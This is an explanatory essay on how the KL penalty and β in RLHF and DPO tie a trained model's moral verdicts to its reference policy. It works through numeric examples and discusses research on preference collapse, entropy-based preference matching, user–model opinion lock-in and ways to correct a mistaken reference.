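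Above that lower limit, β reflects how much weight the new judgments deserve. With rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, the best policy's log-odds for a verdict are the reference's log-odds plus the judges' log-odds divided by β. The two count equally at β = 1, while at β = 0.5 each new judgment counts twice, as if a second independent panel had agreed with the first.

Suppose judges prefer "not permissible" 80% of the time on the promise question, and the reference policy gives that verdict 5% of the time. The trained model will give it 17% of the time with β = 1, 46% with β = 0.5 and 93% with β = 0.25. The lowest β could be reasonable if the reference learned its answer from a few careless SFT examples, but would be hard to justify if the judges were a small or unrepresentative group.

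### One β or several

A single β is simple to state and test, but a value that works on average can be wrong for particular questions. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores for individual questions did not follow the smooth curves of the averages. On one riddle, best-of-100 sampling had already changed the answer from a sponge to a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that sets β separately for each preference pair during training. The method estimates how the model's relative probabilities for the two answers would change under a slightly higher or lower β, and uses that estimate to choose β for the pair. It adds little computation because it needs only outputs that DPO already computes. However, its choice of β depends on the state of training, not on the moral importance of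 a question or the reliability of its labels.

A developer could instead vary β by topic, setting it high where the original model seems trustworthy and low where it handles questions badly. This needs no new algorithm, because the best policy depends only on reward divided by β, so halving the rewards on a topic has the same effect as doubling β there. With the 80% preference above, β = 2 would raise the rare verdict only to 9.5%, compared with 46% at β = 0.5. But someone must decide how high to set β for each topic, which is itself a moral judgment. The separation would also be imperfect, since training on one topic can change answers on another.

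Developers who vary β by uncertainty need to distinguish disagreement among judges from a small number of judges. If judges are evenly divided, the Bradley-Terry reward already favors neither verdict, so raising β because they disagree would count the disagreement twice. The reward does not reflect the number of judges, however. Three votes out of four and 300 out of 400 both give a preference of 75% and the same estimated reward, although the first is much weaker evidence. One simple correction is to add an imaginary vote to each side before calculating the reward. With β = 1, the four judges' votes would then raise the probability of the rare verdict from 5% to 9.5%, and the 400 judges' votes would raise it to 13.6%.

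## How an anchor can preserve the reference model's moral errors

Even when a reward model represents people's opinions perfectly, the model trained with it can give answers that don't match those opinions. Xiao, Li and colleagues trace this to the reference policy in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). The optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), so any bias in the reference carries over into the trained model. They treat this as a bias in the algorithm, separate from any errors in the data.

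With β = 1 and rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, the probability that the trained model gives a verdict is proportional to the reference model's probability of giving it multiplied by the share of people who favor it. Suppose 70% of people favor "permissible" on the promise question and 30% favor "not permissible". If the reference model answers "permissible" 90% of the time and "not permissible" 10% of the time, the products are 0.63 and 0.03, so the trained model answers "permissible" 95.5% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the reference model.

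| Reference (permissible–not permissible) | People | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 70–30 | 95.5–4.5 |
| 50–50 | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| 10–90 | 70–30 | 20.6–79.4 |
| 1–99 | 70–30 | 2.3–97.7 |

Collecting more opinions does not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how concentrated a model's answers are with how concentrated people's are, and splits the gap into two parts. One comes from limited data and imperfect training, and the other comes from the objective and can remain however much data the developer adds. In the 10–90 case, polling ten times as many people would show the same 70–30 preference and lead to the same 20.6%.

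Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference is a legitimate prior. The reference distorts the result if the model should reproduce the 70–30 split, but if the split is evidence about the right answer, it makes sense to combine it with earlier judgments. However, a proper prior loses influence as evidence accumulates and the reference does not, so the Bayesian defense is weakest when a large body of consistent judgments contradicts the reference.

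### When a minority view disappears

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. The reference model gives one of two responses almost all of the probability, and the trained model does the same regardless of what people prefer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead uses the term for what happens in training without a KL penalty, when the highest-scoring response gets all the probability.

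To see how often references are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. If one answer is 20 tokens longer than another and each extra token has a probability of 0.5, the shorter answer is about a million times as probable. Both answers might still give the same verdict, so the measurement only shows collapse between individual texts. A test for collapse between moral verdicts would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that give each verdict.

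Switching to another divergence does not remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference's probability remains a factor in the best policy under f-divergences, a family that includes both orders of KL divergence. In the 10–90 case with β = 1, a penalty of the form KL(reference ‖ policy) would raise the majority view's share only from 20.6% to 26.5%. Most f-divergences also do not reproduce people's proportions when the reference is evenly split.

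Lowering β reduces the reference's influence but exaggerates the size of the majority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate that with β = 0.1 and a 50–50 reference, an 80–20 preference among people becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the trained model. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model with the 10–90 reference would give the majority view 99.8% of the time, though only 70% of people hold it.

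### Training a model to match people's proportions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regularizer that would make the best policy reproduce the reward model's proportions exactly. The regularizer adds a bonus R(π) to each response's reward, where π is the probability the policy gives that response. At the optimum, reward + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. In the desired policy, the reward equals ln π plus a constant, so R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −ln π plus a constant. The solution is R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, so this objective rewards variety. They call it preference matching. Because it has no reference policy, ideal training would reproduce a 70–30 split in the reward model whatever the original model's verdicts were.

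Without a reference, however, the text deteriorated. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which rises as a model gives its tokens lower probabilities, was 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the KL penalty. One Llama answer kept repeating the word "thank". This may have happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model leaves some probability on each. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text whose probability under the reference exceeds a threshold, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

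This compromise is weakest where the reference's moral errors are most extreme. The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which make sense only for single tokens, because a hundred-token answer almost never has a probability that high. If the reference gives "not" a probability of 5% at the point where the verdict is decided, that token falls below every tested threshold and is still subject to the old penalty.

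The researchers measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preference within a pair of responses and the reward model's. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, a reported reduction of 41%. The method divides the reward by β before matching it, so at β = 0.1 the target for a 70–30 preference is 99.98–0.02. At β = 1, the OPT figure fell by only 24%, from 1.17 to 0.89.

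Other measurements make the result harder to interpret. At β = 1, Llama's answers more than doubled in length, from 108 to 254 tokens, and its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. The researchers suggest that the model concentrated on text above the threshold. The experiments used general data on helpfulness and harmlessness and did not count verdicts, so they cannot show whether the model kept minority moral views.

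Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but separate two effects of the KL penalty. The penalty equals a cross-entropy term, which is large when the policy writes things that are improbable under the reference, minus the policy's entropy. Their method gives the entropy a weight α and the cross-entropy a weight β. The best policy is then proportional to

reference probability^(β/α) × people's share^(1/α).

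Setting α = β gives the usual KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the 10–90 reference and the 70–30 preference produce a 65–35 split, so the developer can reduce the reference's influence without greatly exaggerating the majority preference.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Slocum and colleagues got more varied answers at a given quality than they could by sampling more randomly. The best results came from settings between the usual penalty and one that reproduces raters' proportions exactly. One reason may be that favoring the majority helps to filter out random error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to such error. A 30% minority on a moral question could similarly include both considered dissent and careless clicks, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much of each.

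### Whether a stronger penalty makes answers neutral

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) claims that the KL penalty removes emotion from a model's writing. The researchers used PPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, then measured how much the emotional tone of the summaries varied. The variance fell from 0.184 with β = 0.05 to 0.121 with β = 0.1 and 0.073 with β = 0.2.

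This pattern is the opposite of what the objective implies. A stronger penalty should bring a model closer to its reference, and the SFT reference had a variance of 0.210, higher than that of any trained model. The paper attributes the pattern to the penalty suppressing words that are rare under the reference. That could stop a model from becoming more emotional than the reference, but it could not make the model less emotional.

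The design does not help resolve the contradiction, because the comparison has no run without a penalty and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. In the paper's table, about 82% of the KL penalty's own measured effect was negative, compared with 58% for the reward model and 75% for PPO's clipping. The paper wrongly presents the 82% as the penalty's share of the total suppression of emotional words.

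Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and also found the trained models' summaries more neutral, so the shift toward neutral wording may be real. But a reward model that prefers neutral wording could explain the shift as well as a KL penalty could. The study is therefore weak evidence that a KL penalty makes writing more neutral, and it did not examine moral judgments.

### Reasons to preserve earlier judgments

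One argument for the anchor is that it protects broad human judgment from a narrow source of feedback. A reference policy learns from text by a huge number of people, while a round of moral feedback may come from a small team or a single model. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. In its comparison of models with people on dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm one group or another, larger models agreed more with people and varied less among themselves. They may be converging on a moral profile that reflects the whole range of their training data, but another possibility raised in the paper is that larger models are simply more consistent.

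*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It tested frontier models on 116 moral vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each company's larger models were further from the human baseline, and models differed systematically between companies. Frontier models usually go through several stages of fine-tuning, so these differences may come from developers' choices rather than from human writing in general. A reference policy has usually been fine-tuned too, so it may have similar differences.

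A better argument for the anchor is that the new feedback may be wrong. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a labeling team may not represent the range of human preferences, so a model that matched the team perfectly would inherit its biases. Random error can also do steady damage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a process that repeatedly tests several changes to a system and adopts the best one if it appears to beat the current version. If every change is slightly harmful, but too slightly for the test to detect reliably, the process will still sometimes adopt one that got a lucky score. True performance then declines even though every adopted change looked like an improvement. This is more likely when the process tests more candidates, though using more test questions reduces the risk. A KL penalty gives similar protection, although it isn't an acceptance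 test, because it makes the model move less in response to small differences in measured reward.

Slow change could also give people time to notice mistakes, but only if someone inspects the model's verdicts between training rounds. A penalty toward a fixed reference limits how far the model moves, not how quickly. Gradual change requires a high β and a reference that is updated between rounds, and this combination sets no final limit on how far the model can move.

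### Reasons to let them change

*ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current alignment methods ignore how moral beliefs change over time, which increases the risk of value lock-in, the entrenchment of biased values across a society. Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has countered such entrenchment. The paper proposes "progress alignment", in which models learn from historical data how moral beliefs have improved and continue that improvement.

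A KL penalty can resist a moral correction as strongly as it resists a corruption. Suppose a reference policy imitates a society's writings and defends slavery in 95% of its answers, while new judges prefer condemnation 80% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model condemns slavery only 17% of the time. If the reference instead condemns slavery in 95% of its answers and corrupt judges prefer a defense of it 80% of the time, the trained model defends slavery 17% of the time.

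Learning from moral history still requires judgment. Continuing a historical trend makes sense only if the trend was an improvement, and someone has to decide whether it was when choosing the data or checking the results.

In reflective equilibrium, a method described by the philosopher John Rawls, people start from considered judgments, which they made carefully and without obvious distortion. They then adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. A KL penalty also gives weight to earlier judgments, but according to how often the reference model expresses them. A verdict that careless SFT examples happened to repeat gets as much protection as an equally frequent one that reflects long argument. If someone shows that two of the reference's verdicts contradict each other, the penalty for changing either stays the same.

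Some of the reference's stances may well be accidental. Bhatia and colleagues found that datasets chosen to teach models to follow instructions also determined much of what the models expressed about immigration and other contested issues. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a related problem, in which a process reuses the same test questions and a version that once got a lucky score becomes harder for later versions to replace. This could make the process more cautious but keep "an incumbent chosen partly by luck". The paper calls this a possible mechanism and does not isolate its effect.

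A reference's confidence can also block correction, even when the reference is inaccurate. In one robot-control experiment, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's average action at a level that earned only 60% of the best possible performance. Reducing only the variation around that average slowed or prevented learning. Similarly, with β = 1, a verdict to which the reference gives a 0.1% probability reaches an even split only if 99.9% of judges prefer it.

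The value of an anchor depends on the starting model, as training on problems with checkable answers shows. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. On one task, PantryPlan, the small starting model already produced varied solutions, with a diversity score of 0.91. A penalty with β = 0.3 kept the score at 0.93, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 79.7% for rehearsal. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 20.7% with the same β, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal. The failure on MathIR could be detected because the problems had an answer key, but a developer training a model on contested moral questions would not have one.

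### Lock-in between users and models

The judges' opinions may also depend on the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which a model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. The users take the model's answers as independent support for what they already believed, and the next version of the model learns from their increased confidence.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations. The system gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂. People do not realize that the system's belief already includes their own, so they count their evidence twice. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the estimates converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they converge on the truth with probability zero. With 100 people, this happens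 when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, each run by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from the group. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the average rose from near the middle, at 0.5, to around 0.9. Some convergence is unsurprising, since the agents had instructions on how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more notable, but it could be a tendency of this language model.

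Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat-1M, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations. The trend turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When heavy users were followed individually, variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary because other changes over the year could have affected the trends.

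The paper does not model a KL penalty, which could either weaken or strengthen this kind of lock-in. A penalty makes a model learn less from each round of feedback, which resembles lowering λ₁. If 100 people each give the model's belief a weight of 0.2, a λ₁ of 0.05 or less would prevent lock-in. But a model kept close to a fixed reference would also keep presenting users with the reference's stances. If users adopted some of them, their later feedback would appear to confirm that the reference was right, and the developer would have less reason to correct it.

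### Correcting a reference that is wrong

A large enough reward can overcome any reference that gives the better verdict a nonzero probability. In the 10–90 case, lowering β to about 0.28 would restore the 70–30 split among people. The same β would turn a 90–10 reference into 99.5–0.5, and no value of β would bring that reference to 70–30, because it already favors the majority too strongly and the reward pushes it further. To choose β well, a developer has to know beforehand which questions the reference gets wrong and in which direction. The correction can also fail in practice. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty stopped a model from learning new arithmetic that the formula should have allowed.

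Another option is to replace the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes methods that use no reference and methods that average several references. Averaging can cancel errors that point in opposite directions. For example, averaging a reference that splits 90–10 with one that splits 10–90 gives an even split, and with β = 1 the trained model would then match people's 70–30 preference. But most of the models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* leaned the same way relative to Americans, so averaging them would preserve that lean.

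Every replacement for a fixed reference requires the developer to trust some other source of moral judgment. Updating the reference during training carries the judges' errors into later rounds, and training without a reference leaves nothing to limit those errors. The pessimistic reference of Cohen and colleagues passes uncertain cases to people, so the developer needs a group whose judgments it already trusts.

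A developer could instead keep the reference model and reduce the KL penalty where the reference is wrong. Krasitskii and colleagues tried something similar for emotional language. They reduced the penalty by 30% on words that a word list or a classifier marked as emotional, and the variance in tone rose from 0.121 to 0.158. To correct moral errors this way, a developer would need a list of the verdicts or topics on which the reference is mistaken.

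A survey could help to make that list by showing where the reference model's judgments differ most from people's, but it would not show which side is mistaken. If a model gives less weight to loyalty than most Americans do, developers might disagree about whether that is a flaw to correct or an improvement to keep. A survey in a different country might also identify different topics.
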